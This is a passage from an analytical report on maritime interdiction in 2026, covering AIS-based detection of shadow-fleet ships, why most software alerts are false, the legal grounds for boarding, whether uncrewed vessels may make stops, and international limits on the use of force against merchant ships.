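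*DarkVesselNet* (2026), a preprint describing one such system, recommends listing the possible matches when more than one ship fits, and testing near-shore scenes separately because the detector behaves differently there. It also treats "unmatched", "alert" and "illegal" as separate labels. An unmatched spot becomes an alert only if something else about it looks odd, and neither label proves that anyone broke the law.

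Programs can also score a ship's history and paperwork. The Atlantic Council describes shadow-fleet vessels, which move sanctioned cargo outside the official shipping system, as disproportionately old, with opaque owners and no cover from the main mutual insurance clubs. But an old ship with an obscure owner may be carrying legal cargo. The table lists common signals, their innocent causes and ways to check them.

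| Signal | Innocent causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| AIS silence | Poor reception, a broken transmitter, fear of pirates | Did other ships nearby vanish too? Is there a satellite image from those hours? |
| Impossible jump or speed | Jamming, a faulty receiver, another ship using the same identity number | Did nearby ships jump at the same time? |
| Radar spot with no AIS match | A small boat without AIS, a platform, a poor match | Take a second image or send an aircraft |
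| Drifting or an unusual route | Waiting for orders, bad weather, engine repairs | Ask the master and the ship's agent |
| New name, flag or owner | An ordinary sale or refinancing | Ask the registry |

International rules require AIS on most ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages, so many smaller boats have no duty to carry it. Guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, also let a captain switch it off when transmitting might endanger the ship. A crew that switches off AIS near Somalia may be trying to avoid pirates rather than the navy.

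AIS data alone often cannot show whether a gap in a ship's track was deliberate. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025), a study of the Baltic, treats deliberate and accidental gaps alike and fills them with the shortest plausible route or a period at a mooring. That is reasonable for a traffic map, but an officer should never treat the filled-in track as an observation. The researchers mention methods that try to detect deliberate gaps from AIS alone, but say further work is needed to establish whether these are reliable on community-collected data.

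Bad records also make ships look odd. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) found many tankers listed as "moored" while reporting speeds above zero, and many missing values. Crews set the mooring status by hand, and they forget to change it.

Even apparent flight is open to interpretation. Equatorial Guinea claimed that the Heroic Idun confirmed its suspicions by starting its engines and fleeing when the warship called. The Marshall Islands, the tanker's flag state, replied that the warship had made three requests to stop the engines within 50 seconds, and produced a video of the engine slowing down. A ship 336 metres long takes a long time to stop, so a program that uses only its track could easily classify it as fleeing when it is obeying an order to stop.

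### What an alert is worth

Suppose 10,000 ships cross an area in a month and 50 are smuggling. The software flags 90 per cent of the smugglers, or 45 ships. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,950 honest ships, or about 498. That makes about 543 alerts, of which 45, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Most alerts are wrong because there are 199 honest ships for every smuggler, so even a small error rate among honest ships produces more false alerts than correct ones.

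This program classifies about 95 per cent of the ships correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.5 per cent correctly and catch nobody. A vendor's claim of "95 per cent accuracy" is therefore almost useless to a navy, which needs to know what share of alerts turned out to be right, in which waters, and who checked. For half of the alerts here to be right, the program would have to flag fewer than one in 200 honest ships.

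A second indicator helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose that 60 per cent of smugglers and 6 per cent of honest ships have claimed a registry that has no record of them, and that this is unrelated to what triggered the first alert. Then 27 of the 45 flagged smugglers show both signs, as do about 30 of the 498 flagged honest ships. Requiring both signs raises the share of correct alerts to about 47 per cent, but misses 18 smugglers that the first alert caught.

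A second indicator with the same cause as the first adds almost nothing to the grounds for suspicion. If a jammed receiver made a ship appear to jump 80 kilometres, the same false position will probably also give it an impossible speed and a wild turn. The ship then fails three tests under the composite rule above, all because of one false position. The table compares these cases and adds one in which the navy starts with a shorter list of ships.

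| What the officer has | Smugglers | Honest ships | Share that are smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert, 10,000 ships | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| First alert and an independent second sign | 27 | 30 | 47% |
| First alert and a sign with the same cause | 43 | 463 | 8% |
| First alert, but on a list of 250 ships of which 50 are smuggling | 45 | 10 | 82% |

The software and its error rates are the same in the last row. Only the mix of ships has changed, so good intelligence about where to look can matter more than a better algorithm.

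The same arithmetic can make a program's confidence scores misleading. Because smugglers are rare, developers often train on a balanced set, half smugglers and half honest ships. In that set, about 95 per cent of this program's alerts would be right, and it might print "95 per cent" beside each one. At sea, only 8 per cent would be right. *DarkVesselNet* recommends calibrating any probability shown to users against validation data, which means checking that about 95 of every 100 ships scored at 95 per cent are what the program suspects. The validation data must have the same mix of ships as the waters where the navy will use the program.

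The rates in this example are invented, and real ones are scarce. *DarkVesselNet* reports that it still needs labelled data to test its matching precision. The best peer-reviewed measurements estimate how many ships are dark, rather than how many are criminal. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS records and found that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. Being dark is therefore normal for an industrial fishing vessel, and is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

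The European Union's naval mission in the Mediterranean, IRINI, has identified 72 vessels suspected of lacking nationality and confirmed 18 cases of false flags, according to The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026). These numbers do not give an error rate, since the 18 may not all come from the 72, and nobody has established that the remaining ships had valid flags. IRINI had carried out only six flag boardings by early November, so most of the confirmations probably came from asking registries.

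### Whether a score is enough to board

One could argue that a good score should be enough to justify suspicion. Navies have long acted on tips from informants whose reliability they could only estimate, and a program with a known record might be better than most informants. If independent tests in similar waters showed that four out of five ships the program identified as stateless really were, it would seem odd to deny that its alert was a reasonable ground for suspicion.

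A court cannot examine the grounds for suspicion if all it has is a score. In the Heroic Idun case, the judges went through the messages and asked whether each allegation pointed to piracy. They could not have done this with only an anomaly score of 91. Most anomaly scores also measure how unusual a ship is, and Article 110 does not list being unusual as a ground for boarding. For now, a score alone should not justify a boarding, although the facts behind it may.

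In *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet*, Tua, a US Army officer, writes that the law of the sea can strip protection from ships that disable AIS, use false flags or operate as stateless. This blurs the distinction between a reason to ask about a ship's nationality and evidence that it has none. Switching off AIS is a reason to ask, but the ship keeps its nationality. Tua cites James Kraska of the US Naval War College, who reports that the Tifani had its AIS off when US forces approached and that the Majestic X's claimed flag was in dispute. Of these two facts, only the disputed flag bears directly on whether the ship was stateless.

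European boardings have relied on evidence about flags. gCaptain's *EU Naval Force Boards Sanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reports that EU forces boarded the tanker South Star in July to verify its nationality, not simply because it was under sanctions. Morgan's *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (2026) reports that British forces boarded the Smyrtos in June on the ground that Cameroon had removed it and about 35 other vessels from its registry.

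The Midag broadcast a steady AIS track on 13 November, the day EU forces boarded it, so a program looking for gaps in AIS transmissions would have ignored it. But according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026), a shipping database had listed its Zimbabwean flag as false since July, and the boarding team confirmed that the flag was false. In another boarding, announced on 1 December, EU forces found a tanker in the Arabian Sea with no flag, according to PortNews' *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding* (2026).

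An officer about to board a ship should be able to state the grounds for suspicion without citing the software's score. For a ship like the Midag, the officer could say, "It claims Zimbabwe's flag. A shipping database lists the claim as false, and the registry told us this morning that it has no record of the ship." The officer should also know how old each fact is, which innocent explanations someone has ruled out, and whether any two facts come from the same source. If the officer can say only that the program is usually right, someone should call the registry before a team boards.

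Facts about a group of ships deserve less weight than facts about the ship itself. The Maritime Executive's *EU Forces Stop Sixth Tanker in the Mediterranean for Inspection* (2026) describes ships claiming Cameroonian registration as suspect because of widespread fraud, but that suspicion applies equally to every honest ship in the registry. The sixth tanker, the Sun, also had two false flags recorded against it in 2025, which is evidence about that particular ship.

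### Looking closer, boarding and firing

Looking closer requires no legal suspicion, so an alert is a good enough reason to do it even if only 8 per cent of alerts are right. The practical limit is time. Checking 543 alerts at half an hour each takes about 270 hours, so the navy will want to start with the quickest checks.

Boarding requires the reasonable ground described above, and the boarding state may owe compensation if the suspicion is wrong. Two independent signs that together put the chance of smuggling at 47 per cent could well be reasonable grounds in waters where the coastal state enforces its customs laws. On the high seas, the same probability would not justify boarding a foreign ship under Article 110, which does not list smuggling as a ground.

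Whether a ship may be attacked depends on its conduct as well as its identity. Under the San Remo Manual, a belligerent may attack a neutral merchant ship for suspected blockade running only if the suspicion rests on reasonable grounds and the ship, after a warning, intentionally and clearly refuses to stop or resists. For enemy merchant ships, the annotated *San Remo Manual* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) lists conduct that can justify an attack, such as laying mines or carrying troops. Even if a program estimates a 99 per cent probability that a tanker left Bandar Abbas, that score is not evidence that the tanker's master heard a warning.

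### Skewed records and deliberate deception

A program trained on past boardings picks up the patrols' habits about where to look. Suppose two registries, A and B, each have 1,000 ships, of which 20 are smuggling. Patrols distrust A, so they board 300 of its ships and only 30 of B's. On average, they should catch six smugglers from A and 0.6 from B. If the developers count every unboarded ship as honest, A appears ten times as dangerous as B. The program then sends more patrols after A's ships, and their catches seem to confirm that A is more dangerous.

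Counting only the ships that patrols boarded would remove the distortion in this example. In practice, patrols choose ships for many reasons that nobody records, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a hidden compartment. The usual statistical remedy is to inspect some ships at random, but Article 110 does not allow a navy to board foreign ships on the high seas to improve its data. Random checks are easier in port, where the port state has wider powers. A navy can also ask registries about randomly chosen ships without approaching the ships.

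Smugglers also adapt to what the software detects. If silence triggers alerts, a crew can broadcast a false but plausible route instead. In the example of 10,000 ships, if half of the smugglers who used to trigger alerts learned to do this, the program would catch 22 or 23 instead of 45. It would still flag about 498 honest ships, so only 4 per cent of its alerts would be right. *DarkVesselNet* handles gaps and matching but does not detect false positions, and *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* calls for more research on whether open AIS data can be protected against false positions.

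Some ships avoid being boarded by changing their legal status. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) describes shadow-fleet tankers moving openly to the Russian flag. This removes the argument that they are stateless, which was European navies' main ground for boarding them. Such a tanker still has the same age, cargo and route, so a program trained on the earlier shadow fleet would probably give it much the same score, even though that ground no longer applies.

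Deception can also put an innocent ship under suspicion. AIS has no built-in check on who is transmitting, so a smuggler can broadcast another ship's identity number. The software may then show a law-abiding tanker loading at Kharg Island when it is actually off Singapore. A radar image of Kharg won't expose the deception, because it will show a tanker there. Somebody has to look for the law-abiding tanker by checking for a second signal with the same number, asking the owner for its position, and confirming that position with the port or a fresh image.

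## Whether an uncrewed vessel may carry out the stop

Even a state with sound authority and good grounds for suspicion must use a vessel that may lawfully make the stop. UNCLOS reserves most of these powers for warships, military aircraft and certain other government craft, and its drafters assumed that the ships would have people on board. Whether an uncrewed vessel qualifies depends on how one reads a few phrases about officers and crews.

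### What the rules require

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer on the service list must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets warships exercise the right of visit (Article 110), seize ships for piracy (Article 107), carry out hot pursuit (Article 111) and enforce pollution rules (Article 224). Each article also lets other government ships do so if they are clearly marked and authorised for the task, so in peacetime a vessel need not be a warship to stop a foreign ship. An uncrewed coast guard boat with clear markings and written authorisation seems to fit the wording, which mentions neither a commissioned officer nor a crew.

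The procedure also involves people. Under Article 110(2), a warship may send "a boat under the command of an officer" to check a suspect ship's flag. Any further examination takes place on board the suspect ship.

The wartime rules are narrower. The San Remo Manual gives the right of visit and search only to warships and military aircraft, and it defines a warship in much the same words as Article 29. An uncrewed customs boat therefore could not stop a neutral tanker to look for contraband, even if it could lawfully stop a suspected pirate ship.

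### Warship, equipment or government ship

Some naval lawyers think that an officer and crew can satisfy Article 29 without being on board. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, argues that a commander need not make every decision. In Imura's view, an officer who steers the vessel remotely, or who monitors its software and can veto its choices, is still in command. Imura concludes that a vessel whose software acts with no human involvement is not a warship, because the officer may not know what it is doing.

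His main argument is historical. Governments once licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy trade and often escaped official control. States abolished privateering in 1856, and a 1907 convention then set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships, including a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. Article 29 is based on those conditions. He argues that its purpose is to keep armed ships under state control, and that sailors can be under discipline without being on board.

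The obvious objection to using an uncrewed vessel is that the law requires the vessel to be "manned by a crew". The 1907 convention required only that the crew be under military discipline, and the word "manned" was added in the 1950s. Nobody drafting then had remote crews in mind, so the added word is poor evidence that they meant to exclude them. The better argument for allowing uncrewed vessels is based on the rule's purpose, at least while an identifiable officer has live control. That argument gets weaker as the software does more without the officer's knowledge.

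Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels* offers another argument, that sunken warships keep their status with no living crew aboard. The analogy doesn't help much, because states protect a sunken warship as their property, and the question of whether it may stop another ship doesn't arise.

Under its 2022 Commander's Handbook, the US Navy may designate an uncrewed system as a United States Ship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means", according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. Commodore Ian Park, who heads the Royal Navy's legal branch, is also open to uncrewed warships. His slides in *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment* list "can be a warship" among the consequences of counting as a ship.

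A more cautious reading treats the uncrewed vessel as equipment of a crewed warship, like its radar or its helicopter. *Current and Future Legal Implications Regarding the Use of Military Drones* (McLoughlin, 2022) attributes a version of this reading to Rob McLaughlin, an Australian law professor. McLaughlin thinks that remote control makes warship status more likely, but that a craft launched from a mother ship, especially as a sensor, fits more easily as one of that ship's systems. The crewed warship then holds all the legal powers, and nobody has to settle the uncrewed craft's own legal status. This works for a small boat operating within sight of a destroyer, but badly for a larger vessel like Seahawk if it sails far from any crewed ship.

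Some scholars doubt that uncrewed craft are ships. Bartlett, in *Game of Drones*, suggests that they may fall outside the term "vessel" in UNCLOS, and RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research school, argues that Article 94 requires ships to have crews. But the article requires a crew appropriate in number for the type of ship, and other lawyers have argued that for some ships that number is zero. Imura, citing the Australian scholar Natalie Klein, concludes that the flag state may decide what it treats as a ship, as long as the state meets the minimum duties in UNCLOS.

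Britain has used a third category, government vessels on non-commercial service. In oral evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee (*UNCLOS*, 2021), Commander Caroline Tuckett of the Royal Navy said the Navy had registered 23 craft with some autonomy in this category. They included the MADFOX, an experimental boat that had tested a missile launcher, and a small orange survey craft that she said looked nothing like a ship. Registration gave them immunity from foreign interference and the right to pass through other states' waters. It did not make them warships, so on this basis they would have no right to stop merchant ships in wartime.

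Marine Technology News (2025) reports that the Ministry of Defence went further in a submission to the Lords that same month, accepting that an uncrewed vessel could be a warship. Tuckett did not say this in her oral evidence, where she described whether to call the craft vessels at all as one of the big debates.

Putting someone on board doesn't always help a vessel meet Article 29. According to Lawfare, at least two sources place a civilian master mariner on the bridge of the American uncrewed vessels Ranger and Mariner. If that civilian were in command, the vessel would fail Article 29 more clearly than one with nobody aboard and a naval officer commanding it from ashore.

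### What states had done by 2026

Fletcher and colleagues found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. But they see too little agreement among states for this to be a rule of customary law.

States have argued mostly about whether others may seize uncrewed vessels. When China took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded its return. According to McLoughlin, China justified the seizure by calling the object unidentifiable. Iran seized two US Navy uncrewed surface vessels in 2022 and later released them. Sovereign immunity protects a government's vessel from other states but does not give it power over foreign ships.

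The deployments of 2026 don't settle the matter either. The GARC speedboats patrolled, and Seahawk sailed with a carrier group. The three Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas in July did what a missile could have done, so the strike is equally consistent with classifying sea drones as weapons or as warships, which *From technology to law* presents as the two main candidates for their legal status. No public report describes an uncrewed vessel stopping a foreign merchant ship under any of these theories.

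### Giving the signal and keeping up the chase

An uncrewed boat can carry lights, a siren, a loudspeaker and a radio, so it can give the signal to stop that must come before a hot pursuit. Earlier writers excluded radio signals, partly to ensure that the two ships were near each other. But in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration of 2015, between the Netherlands and Russia, the tribunal held that the signal rules must take account of modern technology. McLoughlin still considers it uncertain whether a radio call always counts, and suggests amending the treaty to say that it does.

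A high-altitude drone raises a harder problem, because it can find a ship long before the crew can see or hear it. Suppose a drone photographs a foreign trawler fishing illegally inside a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, and a patrol ship arrests the trawler on the high seas the next day. That arrest would be unlawful under Article 111(6), which requires the aircraft to order the ship to stop and then follow it until another aircraft or ship takes over, unless the aircraft can make the arrest itself. A drone that radios the order while the trawler is still in the zone and stays with it could meet this requirement, if it counts as a military or authorised government aircraft. It is untested whether the chase remains uninterrupted if the operator loses the link but the drone keeps following.

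Uncrewed aircraft have a stronger claim to military status than uncrewed vessels. McLoughlin notes that a 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare defines military aircraft to include those that a disciplined crew controls remotely or programs in advance, and some lawyers think this already reflects customary law. No equivalent wording exists for warships. A navy's uncrewed aircraft could therefore be allowed to exercise wartime powers that its uncrewed vessels are not.

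Small boats are also hard to identify. A tanker's master may not be able to read the markings on a five-metre craft closing at speed. The master also has good reason to fear it, since Houthi forces in Yemen have used remote-controlled boats full of explosives against ships since 2017. The master may well turn away and call for help, which the operator could mistake for a sign of guilt. A crewed warship would avoid much of this if it first radioed the tanker to identify itself and say that the approaching boat belonged to it.

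### Checking papers and taking control

Much of a flag check can be done without boarding. Petrig (2023), in *Maritime Security in the Age of Autonomous Ships*, considers it lawful to read the name and number on a ship's hull from a distance, because this does not interfere with the ship's voyage. Electronic certificates could allow more of the check to be done remotely. Liberia has treated electronic registration certificates as originals since 2006, and anyone can verify them online.

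Petrig reports that the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, disagreed about whether a warship may make a "virtual" visit by breaking into a ship's computers to check its nationality. Some thought this less intrusive than a boarding and saw nothing in the treaty against it. Others said that the right of visit presupposes going on board, and that an electronic search can collect far more than the ship's nationality. The owner might also never learn of the visit, and so could not claim the compensation due under Article 110(3) if it was unfounded. A state that wants to check papers remotely should ask for them openly and record the request.

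An uncrewed boat cannot carry out the examination on board unless it brings people, because somebody has to open the hold. The Royal Navy has tested a version of its Pac 24, the boat that normally carries boarding teams, under remote control from the operations room of the frigate HMS Argyll. An officer in that room could plausibly count as commanding the boat for Article 110(2). But the 2005 SUA Protocol requires boarding officers to show the master government identification, and nobody has settled what the electronic equivalent would be.

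Taking control of a ship also requires people to steer it, guard its crew and preserve evidence. An uncrewed vessel can instead order the master to sail to a port and follow the ship there. The San Remo Manual accepts diversion to a port as a way to complete a capture when circumstances prevent a navy from taking the ship at sea.

The table shows how the three classifications apply to these acts when the state has grounds for the stop and a person supervises the vessel remotely.

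| Act | Warship under remote command | Equipment of a crewed warship | Government ship, not a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, follow, question by radio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order a stop in peacetime | Yes | Yes, on the crewed ship's authority | Yes, if marked and authorised |
| Hot pursuit | Yes | Yes, but doubtful if the crewed ship is far away | Yes, if marked and authorised |
| Check hull markings or certificates sent by the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
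| Examine the ship on board or take control of it | Only with people to board it | Only with people to board it | Only with people to board it |
| Order a wartime stop or diversion | Yes | Yes, on the crewed ship's authority | No |

For a wartime stop, the officer in command of a crewed warship should give the order, and the uncrewed vessel should relay it. The stop is then lawful even if a court later decides that the uncrewed vessel was not a warship. If the navy relies on the uncrewed vessel's own status as a warship, the owner of a captured tanker can dispute that status to get the tanker back.

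### The duty to rescue

Article 98 obliges a flag state to require the master of its ships to help people in danger at sea, as far as the master can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. Coito (2021), a US Coast Guard officer, asks in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* who the master of an uncrewed ship is, and whether the duty can exist without one. Coito notes that the usual international definition of a master is the person having command of a ship. A remote commander could fit that definition, but a vessel run entirely by its own software may have no master.

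At least a dozen states, including the United States, France, Germany and Singapore, hold that the duty to help still applies to a vessel with no crew, according to a survey that Fletcher and colleagues cite. Others think an uncrewed vessel is excused because it cannot help. According to Park's slides, the Royal Navy's guidance for remotely controlled craft is to meet the duty as far as the vessel's capabilities allow. Guidance for fully autonomous craft is still pending.

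An uncrewed Corsair picked up two American aviators off Oman in June 2026, which makes it hard to defend excusing all uncrewed vessels from helping people in distress. Even a boat with no room for survivors can report their position, stay with them or drop a life raft. During an interdiction, the state may have caused the emergency by disabling a ship in rough weather. Before it sends an uncrewed vessel to do that, it should know which crewed ship or helicopter could reach the people on board, and how soon.

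### Stopping a suspect with nobody on board

Smugglers can also use uncrewed vessels. In 2022 Spanish police seized underwater drones that could each carry about 200 kilograms of drugs. Petrig compares the drones to long metal waste containers. Such a craft has no master to hail, no papers to show and perhaps no radio. Tuckett told the House of Lords committee that a navy would struggle even to work out what the vessel was meant to do.

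The legal grounds for a stop are also harder to apply when the suspect vessel is uncrewed. UNCLOS defines piracy as violence by the "crew or the passengers" of a private ship. Someone steering a boat remotely might count as crew, but Petrig finds this harder to argue for someone who launches a vessel that then makes its own decisions. In an earlier chapter, *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law* (2021), Petrig argues for reading such definitions narrowly, because they create crimes and people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. Hot pursuit is easier to justify, since Article 111 refers to a ship that has broken the law, whoever controlled it. The article also lets a coastal state pursue a mother ship for what its boats or other craft did inside the zone.

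Statelessness is probably the best ground for stopping an unmarked drug drone on the high seas, but it applies only if the drone is a ship. A navy could instead pick the drone up and argue that it is a floating object with no flag state to protect it. But China could say the same about the American drone it took in 2016, so a government that wants immunity for its own uncrewed craft has good reason to treat those of others as ships.

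A registered uncrewed cargo ship should be easier to deal with because someone ashore can respond, but that person may be in a third country. A navy might stop a ship registered in one state and steered from another, find drugs, and have nobody to arrest, while the flag state cannot make arrests in the operator's country. Petrig proposes requiring the control centre and its staff to be in the flag state. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, also suggest tying jurisdiction to the control centre, or negotiating more flexible enforcement agreements. Until states do either, registries could at least record who controls each ship and a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

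Tuckett worried that an uncrewed ship might sail off with the boarding team, and a peer added that it might blow up. A sensible procedure would be to call the operator and the registry first, then send an uncrewed boat to look for explosives, and keep people off the ship until the operator has given up control or the engine has stopped. A navy gains most from using its own uncrewed vessel when the ship being stopped is also uncrewed, because the approach is dangerous and there is no master on board to question.

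## Rules on force that the software must follow

When a ship's master refuses a lawful order to stop, how much force a state may use depends on whether it is enforcing the law in peacetime, fighting an armed conflict or defending itself. The same refusal can justify a few shots at an engine in peacetime and an attack on the whole ship in wartime, so a program that recommends force must apply the right set of rules.

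### The peacetime standard

UNCLOS has no express rule on how much force a state may use to arrest a ship. The standard comes mostly from four international cases.

The I'm Alone was a Canadian-registered schooner that carried liquor from Belize to meeting points off Louisiana during Prohibition. A 1924 treaty let the United States board such ships within an hour's sailing of its coast. On 22 March 1929 the US cutter Dexter sank the schooner on the high seas in the Gulf of Mexico. Two commissioners, one from each country, judged the case in reports printed in the United Nations' *S.S. "I'm Alone"* (1935). They accepted that the United States could use "necessary and reasonable force" to board, search and seize the ship, and that it might have been blameless if the ship had sunk by accident as a result. But the Dexter sank the ship on purpose, and the commissioners found nothing in the treaty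 or in international law to justify that.

They recommended an apology, $25,000 for Canada and about $25,700 for the captain, the crew and their families, including the widow and children of a man who died. They recommended nothing for the ship or its cargo, because a group made up almost entirely of Americans controlled both. The force was unlawful even though the Americans were right that the ship was smuggling, so a program that identifies smugglers perfectly would not have changed the result.

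In May 1961 the Danish frigate Niels Ebbesen arrested the Scottish trawler Red Crusader near the Faroe Islands for illegal fishing and put two men aboard. The skipper obeyed at first, then made for Aberdeen with them still aboard. The frigate chased the trawler and hit it with gunfire. In 1962 a British-Danish commission of enquiry found that the frigate's captain had exceeded the legitimate use of force by firing solid shot without warning and by endangering the people on board without a proven need. The commission thought the escape might explain his resentment but could not justify such violence. It also thought he should have kept trying other means.

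Guinean officers had even less excuse for firing on the Saiga, a tanker they arrested in October 1997. The arrest also failed the rules on hot pursuit. The tanker was almost fully loaded, sat low in the water and had a top speed of 10 knots, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. ITLOS's *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999) found that they instead fired live ammunition at the tanker from a fast-moving boat without giving any of the required signals. They met no resistance when they boarded but fired indiscriminately on deck and shot at the engine to stop it, severely injuring two people. Guinea first claimed that the Saiga had tried to sink its patrol boat, and later only that the tanker's wake had endangered the boat.

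The judges set out the normal order of steps for stopping a ship. A patrol vessel first gives a recognised visual or sound signal to stop. If that fails, it may try other measures, including shots across the bows. It may use force against the ship only as a last resort, after these measures have failed, with a further warning and every effort to avoid endangering life. Drew's *MV Saiga (No. 2) Case* considers this decision the one that best reflects modern law enforcement at sea.

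The fourth case shows that a message can be unlawful even if nobody fires. In June 2000 two Surinamese gunboats approached the C.E. Thornton, an oil rig in waters that both Suriname and Guyana claimed. An officer told the rig by radio to leave within 12 hours or "the consequences will be yours", and its managers decided to evacuate. The officer later testified that he had no orders to use force and no suitable weapons. In 2007 the arbitrators in *Guyana/Suriname* accepted that a state may use force in law enforcement if the force is "unavoidable, reasonable and necessary", but found that this message was closer to a threat of military action, which the UN Charter prohibits. They relied mainly on testimony from the people who received the message.

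The arbitrators did not define their three words separately, but the earlier cases help clarify them. Shooting at the Saiga was avoidable because the officers could have boarded it. Sinking the I'm Alone was unnecessary because the cutters needed only to stop it. The captain of the Niels Ebbesen had a real reason to act, since the trawler was carrying off two of his crew, but his response was still out of proportion.

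In *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case* (2026), ITLOS held that changing a ship's course by threatening force breaches the freedom of navigation unless UNCLOS or another treaty justifies it. The Equatoguinean navy had diverted the tanker Heroic Idun by talking of orders to shoot, without firing. A navy that lets software broadcast such warnings automatically has therefore delegated part of the use of force.

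### The right to life

Human rights law also limits intentional killing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary killing, and United Nations principles from 1990 allow police to shoot with intent to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A smuggler's escape does not usually put anyone's life in immediate danger, so a coast guard may not kill him to prevent it, though it may fire at his engine if the steps above have failed.

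The United States has long argued that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. That position does not affect the *Saiga* standard, because ITLOS based it on general international law and considerations of humanity.

The right to life also covers how a state prepares an operation. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights examined a case in which British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three IRA members, believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. They were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed their briefing, but found that Britain had violated the right to life through its planning and control of the operation, partly because the planners had made too little allowance for mistakes in their intelligence. A headquarters using software could easily make the same mistake. If a program scores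 a boat at 91 per cent but the gunner is told it is a "confirmed smuggler", the state can be at fault even if the gunner acts in good faith.

### When a belligerent may attack a merchant ship

In armed conflict, a state may attack military objectives without trying milder measures first. But merchant ships are normally civilian, and the principle of distinction prohibits attacks on civilians and civilian property. Under the San Remo Manual, a merchant ship becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

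A merchant ship can lose its protection by resisting visit and search. An enemy merchant ship risks attack if it refuses an order to stop or actively resists capture. The manual gives a neutral ship suspected of carrying contraband the same protection as a suspected blockade runner. A warship may attack it only after warning it, and only if it clearly refuses to stop. A 1936 treaty rule similarly forbids a warship to sink a merchant ship, or leave it unable to sail, without first putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists.

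Breaching a blockade does not by itself make a ship a lawful target, so a program that treats "blockade runner" as a target category fails to check whether anything else makes the ship one.

A merchant ship can also lose protection by acting for the enemy, for example by laying mines, carrying troops, refueling warships, passing on intelligence or sailing under the escort of enemy warships. This applies even if the ship has not refused to stop, but a neutral ship should get a warning whenever circumstances permit, so that it can change course or unload.

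The difficult cases involve ships that help the enemy's economy. American doctrine has long treated some "war-sustaining" trade, such as oil exports that pay for an enemy's forces, as a legitimate target. The San Remo Manual rejects that broader definition. A program using the American test could classify a loaded Iranian tanker as a military objective because of its cargo, whereas one using the manual would need evidence of a closer link to the fighting. Someone has to choose between these definitions before the code is written.

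The rules also limit attacks on legitimate targets. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Merchant crews are usually civilians, so their lives count in this comparison. The attacker must also take precautions by checking what the target is, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

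In peacetime, proportionality limits a coast guard to the least force that will stop the ship. A belligerent attacking a minelayer in wartime must instead consider whether the civilian deaths would be excessive compared with what the attack would achieve, and may lawfully destroy the ship even if it could have disabled it. Lawyers disagree about how far a belligerent must choose capture when capture is easy. This matters less for ordinary blockade enforcement, because a belligerent may attack only after the ship refuses to stop or resists.

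### Self-defence and hostile intent

Forces at sea may defend themselves in peace and war. The public parts of the US standing rules of engagement divide threats into hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, such as a boat firing on a destroyer. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and under these rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Some allied governments interpret "imminent" more narrowly.

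Sensors can often show a hostile act, but a commander has to infer hostile intent from what the other vessel could do and how it behaves. A boat with a visible weapon that comes within range, aims at the ship and keeps coming after a warning gives strong evidence of intent, while speed and silence are much weaker evidence. In July 2012 a security team on the US Navy supply ship Rappahannock fired a machine gun at a small boat approaching off Dubai and killed an Indian fisherman. The navy said the boat had ignored warnings, but survivors said they had received none. If the survivors were right, the team mistook a fishing boat's ordinary movement for evidence of hostile intent.

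A refusal to stop is not hostile intent either. A master who keeps sailing towards Iran breaks the blockade and exposes the ship to the measures described above, but does not threaten the destroyer alongside. A self-defence rule usually allows faster and heavier fire, so a program that scored silence and a failure to slow down as hostile intent could skip the signals and warning shots.

Under a very broad rule that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described in April 2026, US forces would "shoot to destroy" without hesitation if Iran laid mines or otherwise threatened American forces or commercial shipping (Lopez 2026, *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally*). In an armed conflict with Iran, US forces may attack an Iranian naval boat because it belongs to the enemy's navy, without proof of hostile intent. But fishermen in the Gulf also use fast boats and drop heavy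 objects over the side. A camera can record a boat dropping something, but somebody must still decide whether it was a mine or a fish trap.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Peacetime law enforcement | Attack in armed conflict | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
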